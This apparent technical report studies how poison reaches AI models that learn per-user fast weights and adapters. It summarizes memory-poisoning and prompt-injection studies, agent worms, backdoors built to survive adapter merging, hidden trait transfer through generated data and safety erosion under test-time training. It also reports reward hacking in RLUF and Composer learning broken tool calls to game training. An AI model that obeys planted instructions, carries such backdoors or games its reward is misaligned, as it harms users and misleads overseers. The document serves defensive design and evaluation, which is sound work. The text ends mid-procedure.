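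After a suspected attack, the operator should quarantine every document the assistant read and every note it wrote since the last state known to be clean. Removing that much isn't justified for a routine reset, when there is no particular reason to suspect any of it. Instead, the operator can let the model read older files without updating its fast weights from them until a person or a separate filter has checked them. Bad text in an unchecked file can still mislead the model while it is in the context, but it can't get back into the weights.

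## Poison that isolation does not stop

Isolation keeps users' weights apart, but only one of the three attackers described earlier has to cross that boundary. Isolation does not protect a user from poison in what their own assistant reads, so checking files before the model learns from them matters.

### Another user

Isolation works best against an attacker who writes from their own account. Suppose one of Rosa's competitors spends a week teaching the assistant that restaurant meals are always tax-deductible. If all users share weights, that rule could turn up in Rosa's answers, but with private adapters it changes only the competitor's copy. Private adapters also contain the thumbs-up attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, provided the service doesn't also train the shared weights on those votes. Because this protection comes from the design, nobody has to recognize the attack for it to work.

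The competitor can still post the false rule on a forum that Rosa's assistant is likely to read, or add it to a spreadsheet they both use. But without direct access, the competitor has to guess what her assistant will read, just like an outsider without an account.

### An outsider's document

No published study seems to have measured how long a poisoned document affects a user's private weights. The closest evidence comes from attacks on agents with long-term memory. These memories hold text rather than weights, but like private weights, each belongs to a single user, and the attacks still succeed.

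Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, planted notes that would later push an agent into a harmful action, such as making a payment or leaking data. Across eight models without a defense, the attacks succeeded 51% to 61% of the time, even when up to eight other sessions separated the planting from the harmful action.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document that the victim opens, and who tries to make the assistant store a false memory about its user. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of tests. When the researchers followed the attack from the document to a later conversation, the behavior the attacker wanted appeared in 41.0% to 73.9% of their behavioral evaluations. Models differed a great deal, however. In a test set of 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions,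 Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15.

In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid instructions in ordinary reading material and gave it to two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code. OpenClaw saved the instruction 99.4% of the time from plain text and 67.2% of the time from PDFs, while Claude Code saved it 91.4% and 61.9% of the time. In later sessions, the saved instruction led to a privacy leak in 55.5% of tests on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code, for example by adding the attacker's account to a calendar event. Giving the agent extra instructions as a defense often stopped it from saving the malicious instruction, but did little once the instruction had been saved.

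The way a system loads its memory makes a large difference to how often poisoning succeeds. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, ran the same model in two agent programs. OpenClaw looks up notes only when the agent decides to search for them, while HERMES puts its saved memory into the instructions at the start of every session. Malicious notes got into memory 34% of the time on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES. Of the notes that got in, 17% affected a later session on OpenClaw and 65% did on HERMES. Combining the two stages for each type of attack gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

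A private adapter resembles HERMES in that the service applies it to every request, so no search has to find the poison first. Weights store details less exactly than a text file does, so the percentages measured on text memories can't be applied to adapters. But a private adapter can probably also hold poison for many sessions without further action by the attacker.

Text also helps the defender because a note can be labeled with its source. Louck's defense relies on such labels. If an agent summarizes a suspicious web page in its own words, the summary keeps the page's low trust rating. The agent can't make a payment based on that summary unless two independent trusted sources agree or the user approves that payment. In Louck's tests, the defense cut successful attacks to zero without blocking legitimate actions that had proper confirmation. It doesn't stop a poisoned note from biasing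 an ordinary answer, and it assumes that the system labels each source correctly.

A weight matrix can't carry labels like these, so with fast weights the service has to make the decision before the write, while it can still identify the source of each piece of text. Input filters usefully complement isolation at that point, but the best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught only 68% of the poisoned inputs.

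### Users who weaken their own copy

The third attacker is a user who wants the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Isolation doesn't stop this attacker, because the user who changes the weights is also the one who benefits. Frequent resets may not help either: in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that safety behavior eroded even though the weights were reset after every request.

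Some users may make their copy less safe without meaning to. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on certain harmless examples can make a model less safe. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that the damage was greater with smaller training batches. This could be a problem for private adapters, because a service that learns from one person's conversations may have only a few examples to train on at a time.

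Isolation keeps the damage in one account, so other users' copies still refuse harmful requests. This helps if the weakening of refusals was accidental, but much less if the user wanted instructions for a weapon, because a single copy that complies can provide them.

A provider therefore needs some protection that the user's writes can't change. For example, a separate model with fixed weights can check requests and answers. The provider can also test whether an adapter still refuses dangerous requests after each training job, and restore the previous version if it doesn't. That test comes too late for fast weights that change within a single request, so protection there has to come mainly from the separate model. If the model's checks aren't good enough for some kinds of request, the safest choice is to answer those with the shared weights alone.

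### Is a private copy easier to poison?

If the success of poisoning depended on the share of examples that are poisoned, isolation would make each user's private adapter easier to poison, because it has little other data to learn from.

In the experiments on pooled training, however, the number mattered much more. One of the formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gives a sense of how much:

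success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples in it. For a 50% success rate, the formula gives a β of about 17 when n is 1,000 and about 20 when n is 100,000. If the formula is roughly right, when a user switches from a private dataset to one a hundred times larger, the attacker needs only about three more poisoned examples.

A private copy may be easier to poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the end of fine-tuning, they needed fewer poisoned examples after a small amount of clean training than after a large amount. They don't have a good explanation for this. If it also holds for private adapters, an adapter would be easiest to poison when it is new or has just been fully reset. A builder may also choose a high learning rate so that the adapter can learn from the little data it gets, and a higher rate lowers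 the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs.

On the other hand, isolation leaves the attacker fewer ways to insert examples. They can write to a pool from their own accounts as often as they like, but they can reach Rosa's adapter only through material that she or her assistant opens. This helps less if a single document can produce dozens of training examples, so a service should limit how many examples it takes from any one source. With a limit of five, an attacker who needs 17 examples has to get Rosa's assistant to read at least four documents. The service also has to recognize when several documents come from the same sender.

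A private copy is probably somewhat easier to poison than a pool, but that difference looks small compared with the difference in how many people are exposed. In the earlier example, one successful attack on a pool exposed hundreds of thousands of times as many people as one on a private copy.

### Documents, retrieval stores and messages

Even when no user can change another's weights, their assistants may still read the same things and send each other text.

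Shared documents are the simplest way for poison to spread between users. Suppose Rosa's assistant has learned a false account number from the malicious invoice and puts that number into a payment guide for her office. Her colleague Sam's assistant reads the guide and learns the number too. The isolation rule still holds, because every write has stayed with its owner. Under the definition given earlier, Sam's answers may depend on everything Sam's own sessions have taken in, which now includes the guide.

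Poison can reach many more people through a shared retrieval store, a collection of documents from which the software pulls passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's context. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of financial trading agents, cites an attack in which five planted passages per question corrupted the answers 90% of the time. Of the 15 trading schemes the study examined, 14 used news, so a single false story could mislead many agents at once. If those agents also learn from what they read, each may keep a private copy of the falsehood.

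Agents can also pass poison to each other in messages and files. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes Morris II, an experimental worm that spread by email. An assistant that processed an infected message leaked data and sent the malicious text to other assistants. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports attacks that spread between different agent programs through files the agents keep. These worms spread as text and don't need to change any weights. If an assistant has fast weights, however, deleting the message or file might not remove the behavior, because the assistant could have already learned it.

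Access controls can narrow these routes. An assistant that can read a company-wide folder may not need permission to write to it. And if the service marks text as written by an assistant, other assistants can use it to answer a question without learning from it.

### Merged adapters

A provider that wants to combine what several users have taught the model can merge their adapters. The usual method adds the changes together:

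merged weights = shared weights + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + …

Each Δ is the change made by one adapter, and each λ sets how much of that change to keep. Merging undoes isolation by design, so the important question is how much poison survives the merge.

An attacker may need to control only one of the adapters being merged. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes merging as highly susceptible to backdoors, even if the attacker knows nothing about the other adapters and has no access to the merging process. Defenses that try to subtract the backdoor from the merged weights also tend to damage useful abilities. Zhu and colleagues report better results from adding a separately trained correction.

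Whether a backdoor survives merging depends on its design, though. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined three versions of an 8-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned with LoRA. An ordinary backdoor in one of them worked every time before the merge and never afterwards. A backdoor designed to survive merging still worked 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and the merging method. It lowered scores on normal inputs by at most 3.4 percentage points, so a routine quality check could easily have missed it.

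The attacker who built that stronger backdoor had complete control over how the malicious version was trained. A user whose adapter the service trains from ordinary conversations doesn't have that control, and would presumably find it much harder to produce more than an ordinary backdoor. This is a good reason not to let users upload adapters for merging, but it doesn't prove that adapters trained by the service are safe to merge. The evidence that the ordinary backdoor fails comes from a small set of experiments, none of which tried to poison an adapter through conversation.

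Merging also offers less protection when many adapters contain the same poison. If a provider averages 100 adapters and one is poisoned, the merged weights contain 1% of that adapter's change. But if a popular web page has put the same change into 60 of them, the merged weights contain 60% of it.

### Training on users' outputs

Text that a private copy generates can also carry poison into the shared weights if the provider later trains on it. The text can repeat a false claim or, less obviously, pass on a trait that it never mentions.

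In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with lists of numbers. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate the lists. A student model trained on those numbers picked up the trait.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a backdoor can pass the same way. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student model trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French. It then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and on none with a man's name.

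In the original owl experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model. In a service with private adapters, every user's copy meets this condition because it starts from the same shared weights, so a trait could pass from one copy to another.

The amount of data required makes an accident less likely. In one version of the backdoor experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used 90,000 number sequences and trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of the tokens it chose. A version that used only the generated text took 4.5 million sequences. One poisoned user would be unlikely to produce that much, but thousands of users with the same implanted behavior might.

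A deliberate attack may depend less on chance. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, adapted the effect into a poisoning attack that worked regardless of which model produced the data and which model trained on it. The attack survived all 11 data-level defenses they tried, including one in which another model paraphrased every example.

Paraphrasing also failed as a defense in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), where student models learned a preference for an animal from faithful rewordings of unrelated text. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. A filter based on the text's meaning would therefore detect little.

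The study suggests recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly. For a service with private adapters, this means recording which adapter was active when the model wrote each answer. The simplest safe rule is not to train the shared weights on answers written with a private adapter active. If the provider needs generated examples, it can produce them with no private adapter loaded.

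### A flaw that every copy shares

Isolation gives each user separate weights, but every user starts from the same model, so an attack that works on one user may work on most of the others. Pulipaka and colleagues looked for this kind of attack and developed a reusable template for planting false memories. An attacker could adapt the template to many goals and documents, and it worked on several companies' models.

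The earlier estimate assumed that a page read by 100,000 users' assistants has an independent 1% chance of poisoning each copy, so that it would poison about 1,000. If all the copies respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that the page poisons none of them and a 1% chance that it poisons all 100,000. The expected number is 1,000 in both cases, but poisoning every copy is a realistic risk only when the copies respond alike.

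Real copies would fall in between, because their adapters and conversations differ. A reset could make them more alike, since it returns each copy to the same starting state with the same flaw. When a provider finds an attack that works against one user, it should assume others are vulnerable and fix the shared model, or turn off learning from the affected kind of input until it can do so.

### How poison can spread between isolated assistants

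These routes can form a chain, in which one poisoned assistant writes a document that poisons a second, and the second writes documents of its own. Whether the chain dies out depends on R, the average number of other assistants that each poisoned assistant poisons.

Suppose a poisoned assistant writes 20 shared documents before its next reset, and each document has a 3% chance of implanting the behavior in one other assistant. Then

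R = 20 × 0.03 = 0.6

The first assistant poisons 0.6 others on average, those poison 0.36 more, and so on. Counting the first assistant, the expected size of the outbreak is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 1/0.4 = 2.5

Most of these outbreaks are very small. There is a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) that the first assistant poisons no others at all.

If the chance per document doubles to 6%, R becomes 1.2. Each round is then larger than the last on average, so the outbreak can keep growing until few assistants are left to poison. With these numbers, about two-thirds of outbreaks would still die out by chance.

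Halving the reset interval solves the problem in this example. If assistants write at a steady rate, each produces only 10 documents while poisoned, and R falls back to 0.6. A fairly modest change in the schedule can therefore limit the poison to two or three assistants instead of most of a company's.

However, a reset doesn't remove the documents. If they stay in a shared folder for years, more assistants will read them, and the chance that each document eventually poisons somebody could be much higher than 6%. Reducing what assistants learn from shared files may be more effective. If assistants learn from only one shared document in ten and just read the rest, R falls from 1.2 to 0.12 without any change to the resets.

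The average can also hide a few assistants that matter far more than the others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites research on computer viruses, which found that an infection persists only above a certain rate of spread. In networks where a few members have very many connections, that threshold falls toward zero. An assistant that maintains the template every employee opens would be one of those members, so it should probably not learn from its inputs at all.

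Nobody has measured R for poison that spreads through fast weights, and the figures above are invented. For attacks that spread as text, *AgentWorm* (2026) projects an R of 21 to 32, assuming that each agent is in contact with five others per cycle and that operators clean up 5% of infected agents each cycle. By the same formula, operators would have to clean up roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of infected agents each cycle to bring R below 1. If poison in weights spread nearly as easily, stopping it through more frequent resets alone would be impractical.

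## What is lost without pooled learning, and how to regain part of it

A provider could stop poisoning from spreading between users through merged adapters and retraining by never combining what users teach the model. But each user would then have to teach their own copy everything, including things that thousands of others have already taught theirs.

### What separate learning gives up

New users lose the most. Suppose Rosa's assistant took two months to learn how restaurants in her city report tips. If another bookkeeper from next door signs up, that person's assistant starts from the shared model and has to learn the same practices on its own.

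Rare cases are also hard to learn without pooling. If a fault in an accounting program hits one user in 10,000 each month, a company with 1,000 employees has about a 10% chance of seeing it in a given month, while a service with a million users sees it about 100 times a month. *SkillClaw* (2026), which describes a system for sharing procedures between agents, says that one user rarely supplies enough evidence to tell a generally useful fix from one that suits only that user.

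Each user also has to make the corrections that everyone needs. When a tax rate changes, a million users have to correct their own copies, which takes about 33,000 hours at two minutes each. People who don't notice the mistake will never correct it.

Storage is the least important loss, since even a million private adapters fit on ordinary disks.

### What shared models have gained from their users

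Several companies have measured what a shared model gains when it learns from its users. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on corrections by programmers at Tencent Cloud. Their software waits until a programmer has finished editing the spot where the model made a suggestion, then treats the code left there as the right answer. Over five months, as the researchers improved how they selected and cleaned 50,000 such examples, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it rose from 25.01% to 37.55%, so much of what the model learned from one group also helped others.

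In a separate test on Python code, the model kept improving as the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000. The average user made 273 completion requests a day, so one user would need about two years to make 200,000.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its shared Composer model from users' reactions as often as every five hours. In live tests that Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Each update uses billions of tokens of interactions, and the signal is so noisy that progress shows only with large batches, so a private adapter could hardly learn this way from one person. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that daily updates from shoppers' clicks improved the suggested searches on Taobao's homepage throughout a ten-day test.

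Some of the measured gains may not be real improvements. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions received 9.7% more of them, and a more aggressively trained version received 28% more. But the aggressive version also showed reward hacking, which means it learned to score well without being more helpful. Composer learned to make broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded examples with broken calls. A pooled model can evidently learn bad behavior from its users' reactions even when nobody is attacking it.

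None of these deployments compared a shared model with private adapters. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of scopes in *Who Remembers What?*, using text memory. They gave five simulated users seven AI agents and a set of computer tasks, many of which came up again for other users. The gains below are relative to agents with no memory.

| Who could read a saved lesson | Gain in tasks passed | User preferences still followed |
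|---|---|---|
| One user working with one agent | 4.3 points | 80% |
| One user working with any agent | 8.8 points | 37% |
| Everyone | 11.5 points | 11% |
| A different group for each lesson | 16.3 points | 89% |

Sharing everything helped agents pass more tasks, but they followed preferences 11% of the time, the same as agents with no memory. The mixed design did best on both measures. It uses separate writers for private and reusable content, so the one that writes shared lessons never receives text marked as private. However, the repeated tasks favored sharing, and the simulation included no one trying to plant a false lesson.

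Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, found a smaller benefit. On web tasks, sharing lessons between users raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points over private memory, depending on the model. Private memory accounted for 60% to 77% of the total improvement over no memory. Sharing helped most when users had little relevant experience of their own. Agents that also saw other users' preferences were usually less successful than agents that saw only the shared lessons.

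### When pooling should help

A simple statistical model shows when pooling should matter. Suppose each user has an ideal value for some setting, such as summary length, and these values have variance τ² across users. The system observes each user's ideal value n times, each time with random noise of variance σ².

A private system averages the user's own n observations, and its expected squared error is σ²/n. A fully pooled system uses one value for everybody. With many users, that value is almost exactly the average of their ideal values, so the expected squared error is about τ², the variance of those ideal values.

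Partial pooling combines the two:

estimate = w × (user's own average) + (1 − w) × (everyone's average)

Its error is w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ². The best weight is w = nτ²/(σ² + nτ²), which reduces the error to

σ²τ²/(σ² + nτ²)

The table uses σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1.

| Observations per user | Private error | Fully pooled error | Partly pooled error | Weight on the user's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.067 | 33% |
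| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.009 | 91% |

Partial pooling removes two-thirds of the private error with five observations, but only about 9% with 100. A private copy therefore loses little on things its owner does every day. The loss can be large on most other subjects, because even a heavy user has given the assistant few examples of them.

A small pool can provide most of the benefit of partial pooling. A pool of K users, including the one in question, provides a fraction 1 − 1/K of the benefit of an unlimited pool, so ten users are enough for 90%. This applies only to things on which every member supplies data, and a pool of ten is nearly useless for a fault that hits one user in 10,000 each month.

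### What an average hides

Now suppose that 1% of users are attackers who all shift their reports by B in the same direction. Everyone's average then moves by 0.01B. With five observations per user, an honest user's estimate puts two-thirds of its weight on that average, so it moves by about 0.0067B. The error becomes

0.067 + (0.0067B)²

Partial pooling stays better than private learning until B is about 55. Honest users' averages have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²/n), or about 0.55, so a shift that large would put the attackers' values about 100 standard deviations from normal, where even a crude filter would catch them.

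This calculation makes pooling look very safe because it assumes that everyone reports on the same thing. An attacker can instead target a subject that few people discuss. Pooling stops helping when B exceeds √(τ² + σ²/n)/ε, where ε is the attackers' share of the reports on that subject. Suppose only 100 honest users out of a million mention a particular supplier's bank details, and 100 attackers start mentioning them too. The attackers make up 0.01% of all users but supply half the reports, so the limit on B falls from 55 to 1.1, or two standard deviations. A filter for extreme values might let most of those reports through.

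Average error also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose pooling prevents 50,000 ordinary mistakes, such as overlong summaries, in a million answers but also lets an attacker implant a behavior that sends ten payments to a thief. The error rate still falls by about five percentage points, but pooling does more harm than good if each stolen payment is worse than 5,000 ordinary mistakes. Most of the evidence on partial pooling consists of accuracy scores, which don't measure how much harm each mistake does.

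### Eight private numbers instead of a private adapter

Partial pooling in a language model means learning once what users have in common and keeping only their differences private. Sui, Malla and colleagues built such a system, LINEUP, in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (2026). They compared it with OPPU, from *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024). OPPU trains a private adapter for each user over a frozen base model.

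Sui and colleagues first measured how much private adapters have in common. They found that the 32 most useful directions from one group of users' adapters, only 0.8% of those available, captured 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size. Random directions captured 0.78%. Separate adapters evidently use much of their capacity to learn the same things.

LINEUP learns those common parts from one group of users and then freezes them. They form a bank of 32 small LoRA adapters, called factors, each of rank 4. When somebody new arrives, the system uses that person's history to find relevant factors and the current request to set their weights. Each request uses four factors. LINEUP then makes a small correction to the model's internal signals:

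h becomes h + aVc

Here h is the signal at one layer and token, V is a shared matrix, and a determines which tokens receive the correction. The eight numbers in c are specific to the user. The system estimates them from the user's history, then refines them in ten training steps that change nothing else. An OPPU adapter in the same experiments had 4.19 million parameters.

| | Private adapter (OPPU) | Shared bank and eight private numbers (LINEUP) |
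|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at tagging movies | 0.619 | 0.645 |
| Accuracy at sorting news, one past example | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Accuracy at sorting news, full history | 0.801 | 0.822 |
| Private storage per user | 8.39 MB | 16 bytes |
| Total storage for 1,024 users | 8.6 GB | 151 MB |

LINEUP also had the best average score on all 12 measures across six tasks, although the base model, Llama-2-7B, is old. The researchers calculated the storage figures from parameter counts. The bank takes up nearly all of LINEUP's 151 MB, so private adapters would take less space with fewer than 17 users.

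With one past example, OPPU's private adapter had a macro-F1 score, which gives every news category equal weight, of 0.536. This was the same as the model's score without personalization, while LINEUP scored 0.560. With full histories, averaging about 220 records per user, OPPU scored 0.556 and LINEUP 0.621. The gap grew with more data, although the simple statistical model suggests it should shrink. A likely reason is that 220 records are still very few for training 4.19 million parameters.

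The comparison also understates the value of pooling, because both systems started from a model already adapted to the task with other users' data. On movie tagging, that adaptation raised accuracy from 0.032 to 0.470, and OPPU's private adapters then added 0.149. Part of the first gain probably came from learning the answer format, which a provider could teach with examples written by its own staff. But a private adapter trained without any pooled data would have started from a much worse model.

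Sui and colleagues report no poisoning test of either design. Once LINEUP's bank is frozen, a poisoned document can affect the user's eight numbers and the choice of factors, but it can't add a new factor. As with any very small adapter, this limit probably makes it harder to plant a false bank account number than to make the model careless.

The bank is a bigger concern because a backdoor in one of its factors could affect anyone whose history and requests lead the system to use that factor. The bank is part of the shared weights, so the people whose data trains it have to be trusted or checked.

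### Training the shared parts once

The safest partly shared design trains the bank once on vetted data and never updates it from customers' conversations. The Separable Expert Architecture does this with its four shared adapters. Because customers can't write to the bank, their copies stay isolated from each other under the original definition.

Vetting a bank is much easier than vetting everything a base model was trained on. LINEUP's movie-tagging data contained 3,181 questions from 829 users. A person spending one minute on each question could read them all in about 53 hours, although the users' histories would need checking too. Reading won't catch every poisoned example, because some can look harmless.

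The main drawback is that the bank gets out of date. It can't learn about a software library released after its training, and the vetted data will lack many of the rare problems that only customers run into. Users still have to teach their own copies about those.

### Adding lessons after a delay

A provider that wants newer lessons can collect them in a holding area, review them, and add the approved ones in occasional training runs. Hu and colleagues' system has two similar stages. Each agent first distills lessons for its own user, and only changes accepted at that stage are considered for the shared pool. The software is also instructed to replace personal details with instructions to look them up. For example, a shared lesson might include an instruction to check the user's preferred naming style, but not a particular user's style.

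They designed this process to make lessons more useful, not to stop attackers, and the reviewer is a language model that an attacker might fool. Commercial systems also have some checks. Dong and colleagues filter out malicious code patterns and passwords, and Cursor tests each new version of Composer before releasing it. Neither account includes a test against deliberate poisoning. Quality tests alone are a weak defense, since the poisoned votes in *LLM Hypnosis* barely changed general-knowledge scores.

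Delay gives victims time to complain and the provider time to discover that an account was stolen. A five-hour cycle leaves little time for either. But if the provider waits a month, users will keep running into the same known error in the meantime.

It makes sense for a provider to start by pooling lessons it can verify without trusting the sender. For example, it can run a proposed code fix or look up a new tax rate on an official website, though it is harder to verify that most professionals prefer a certain software package. Once the provider has confirmed a lesson, it can write new training examples itself, with no private adapter loaded, so that the shared weights are never trained on users' own text. This takes more work than training on conversations directly, but it keeps most of the benefit of pooling for corrections that everyone needs.

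### Clipping and robust averaging

Some systems combine users' weight updates instead of their text. In federated learning, each user's device trains its own copy of the model, and a server averages the changes. People can't learn much from reading these updates, so the server limits their influence mathematically.

Clipping shrinks any update larger than a limit c:

Δ becomes Δ × min(1, c/‖Δ‖)

where ‖Δ‖ is the update's size. Suppose four users send changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to one weight, and an attacker sends 50. The plain average is 10.8. Clipping at 2 reduces it to 1.2. Taking the median, one form of robust averaging, gives 1.0.

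The same methods can discard useful knowledge. If three specialists in a group of 100 need a weight to change and the other 97 send zero, the median update is zero. *Ditto* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) notes that robust methods may filter out rare but informative updates, which are often the ones that make pooling worthwhile.

Ditto was an early attempt to get the benefits of pooling while limiting the damage from attackers. Each device k trains a private model vₖ that stays close to a shared model w*, by minimizing

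Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2)‖vₖ − w*‖²

Fₖ is the model's error on the device's own data. With λ = 0, learning is fully private, and as λ grows, the private model approaches the shared one. In the summary-length example, the best λ without attackers is σ²/(nτ²). With five observations, this λ equals 2, which again puts a third of the weight on the user's own data.

Li and colleagues tested Ditto on images of handwritten characters, using attackers who enlarged their malicious updates to dominate the average.

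| | No attack | 20% of devices malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Private models | 62.8% | 62.0% |
| One shared model | 80.4% | 31.4% |
| Ditto | 83.4% | 61.3% |

Under attack, Ditto did about as well as learning alone, so its users lost little beyond the benefit of pooling. Clipping by itself was less dependable. In a related comparison, accuracy with clipping alone was 79.5% when 10% of devices were malicious and 6.1% when 20% were. Ditto combined with clipping reached 81.3% at 10% and 67.2% at 20%. A private part can therefore be a useful backup when protection of the shared part fails.

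In these tests, the devices chose λ partly according to whether the attack was strong, which a real device may not know. Li and colleagues measured general damage and left backdoors to future work.

Later research shows that keeping part of the model private is not a reliable defense against backdoors. In *BAPFL* (2025), an ordinary backdoor attack succeeded more than 80% of the time in standard federated learning but only about 10% to 20% of the time when users shared just part of what their models had learned. The paper then develops an attack for partly shared systems. According to *DCInject* (2026), researchers first expected training on each user's own data to dilute backdoors, but others then built attacks that persisted.

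*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test to shared fast weights. Ten clients ran image classifiers that adapted while in use, and a server regularly combined their updates. Five of the clients were malicious and poisoned half of their own images. They saw the combined model but not the honest clients' images or updates. They kept their updates within normal size limits, so clipping would have done little to stop them.

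On CIFAR-100-C, a set of degraded photographs, honest clients using the TENT method reached 67.2% accuracy without pooling updates and 55.2% with ordinary averaging. Two methods that personalize the pooling, pFedGraph and FedAMP, scored about the same as ordinary averaging, at 55.2% and 55.4%. A model that never adapted scored 53.2%, so the attack removed most of the benefit of adapting when clients pooled their updates.

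Half the clients being malicious is an extreme case, but pooling didn't help in this experiment even without an attack. Accuracy was 68.6% without pooling and about 68.1% with it, so the clients took on the risk of poisoning and gained no accuracy. A provider should therefore measure whether pooling improves its own service before working out how to make it safe.

With the CoTTA method, honest clients' accuracy fell from 66.2% to 61.7% during the attack even when no clients pooled updates. About one point of that drop could be due to the images those clients received, since the unadapted model also did slightly worse on them. The rest is hard to explain if the clients exchanged nothing.

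### Differential privacy

User-level differential privacy limits how much one person's entire history can affect a trained model. In its simplest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one user changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy setting. Training programs usually clip each user's contribution and add random noise, which normally provides a slightly weaker guarantee that has a small chance of failing.

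The limit is designed for privacy, but it also applies to poisoning, including attacks that nobody notices. Suppose training has a 0.1% chance of producing a bad behavior without an attacker. With ε = 1, one malicious account can raise that chance to at most 0.27%. The protection weakens quickly as more accounts work together. Five could raise the chance to about 15%, and with seven the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

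The limit applies equally to honest users. If one expert discovers how to fix a rare fault, differential privacy stops the fix from reaching everyone else through that person's data. Corrections that thousands of people supply can survive the noise, so the method suits common corrections much better than rare ones. Iftee and colleagues point out that clipping, robust averaging and differential privacy all reduce the risk of poisoning without eliminating it, and often reduce performance too.

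Each user's private part of the system needs no such noise to protect other users, because no one else uses it. A partly shared design can therefore lose less accuracy than a fully shared one with the same privacy setting.

### Pooling within an organization

For many businesses, pooling only within the company seems the best compromise. Colleagues tend to want similar things, so a small pool of them can be more useful than a much larger pool of strangers. Suppose the variance τ² is 0.1 among all users but only 0.02 within a company of 50. With five observations each, partial pooling within the company gives an error of about 0.022, compared with 0.067 for a pool of all users. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions of Composer adapted to particular organizations.

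If learning is pooled only within a company, a successful attack reaches that company instead of every customer. The company also issues the accounts, which makes it harder for an outsider to join the pool. It still has to review what goes into its adapter, because employees can open poisoned documents.

Rare faults remain a problem for small pools. A company could pass a general lesson to the provider as text, without the data it came from, and the provider could verify the lesson before teaching it to the shared model. This might recover much of what the company's own pool can't learn, but no published study seems to have measured the effect.

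### Fake accounts

A person can open many accounts, and most of these defenses assume that each account is a separate person. If a provider accepts at most five training examples from each account, an attacker who needs 90 examples, the upper end of Souly and colleagues' range for GPT-3.5-turbo, needs 18 accounts. The attack would cost $360 if accounts cost $20 a month, and could cost almost nothing if accounts were free.

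Fake accounts can also outnumber honest users on an obscure subject, which defeats the median, or raise the limit set by differential privacy too high to offer meaningful protection. If a provider requires five users to confirm a lesson before adding it, one attacker can confirm it from five fake accounts.

Iftee and colleagues mention one defense against this problem, FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates look too similar. But when a software library changes, honest programmers also send similar corrections. Penalizing similarity could therefore suppress the lessons most worth sharing, and an attacker could avoid the penalty by varying the wording of each fake account's messages.

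It is probably better to make each independent vote hard for an attacker to get. The provider can count paying organizations instead of accounts, group accounts that share a payment method, and ignore accounts less than a few months old. Stolen accounts can still get past these checks. The provider also learns less from new users, who often run into problems that experienced users have learned to work around.

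## Testing whether isolation holds

Users rely on their private weights staying private, whether or not the service pools some of their learning. An evaluator can test this with harmless marker data on a copy of the service. The four tests below cover leaks between users, incomplete resets, failures under load, and the effect of a write inside its own scope. No published study seems to have run all four on a model with fast weights, so they borrow from tests of related systems.

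### Choosing a marker

A good marker is an invented fact that the model couldn't guess, such as "the fern in the Tilbury office is named Admiral Pickles". Each test account should have its own marker, so that if one appears in the wrong account, the evaluator can tell which account it came from. A second marker should strengthen a habit, such as ending answers with a penguin joke, because models may learn habits more easily than new facts.

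The evaluator must also confirm that user A's copy learned the marker, by asking it about the fern in a new session with an empty context and no saved notes. If that copy never learned the name, the name's absence from user B's answers is not evidence of isolation.

### The twin-run test

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, prove that noninterference fails exactly when one user's inputs can have a causal effect on another user's outputs while all other inputs stay fixed. An evaluator can therefore look for leaks with a controlled experiment:

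1. Save a snapshot of the whole test system, and fix the random seeds, software and hardware.
2. Run B's requests while A does nothing.
3. Restore the snapshot and repeat step 2, to see how much B's results vary without A.
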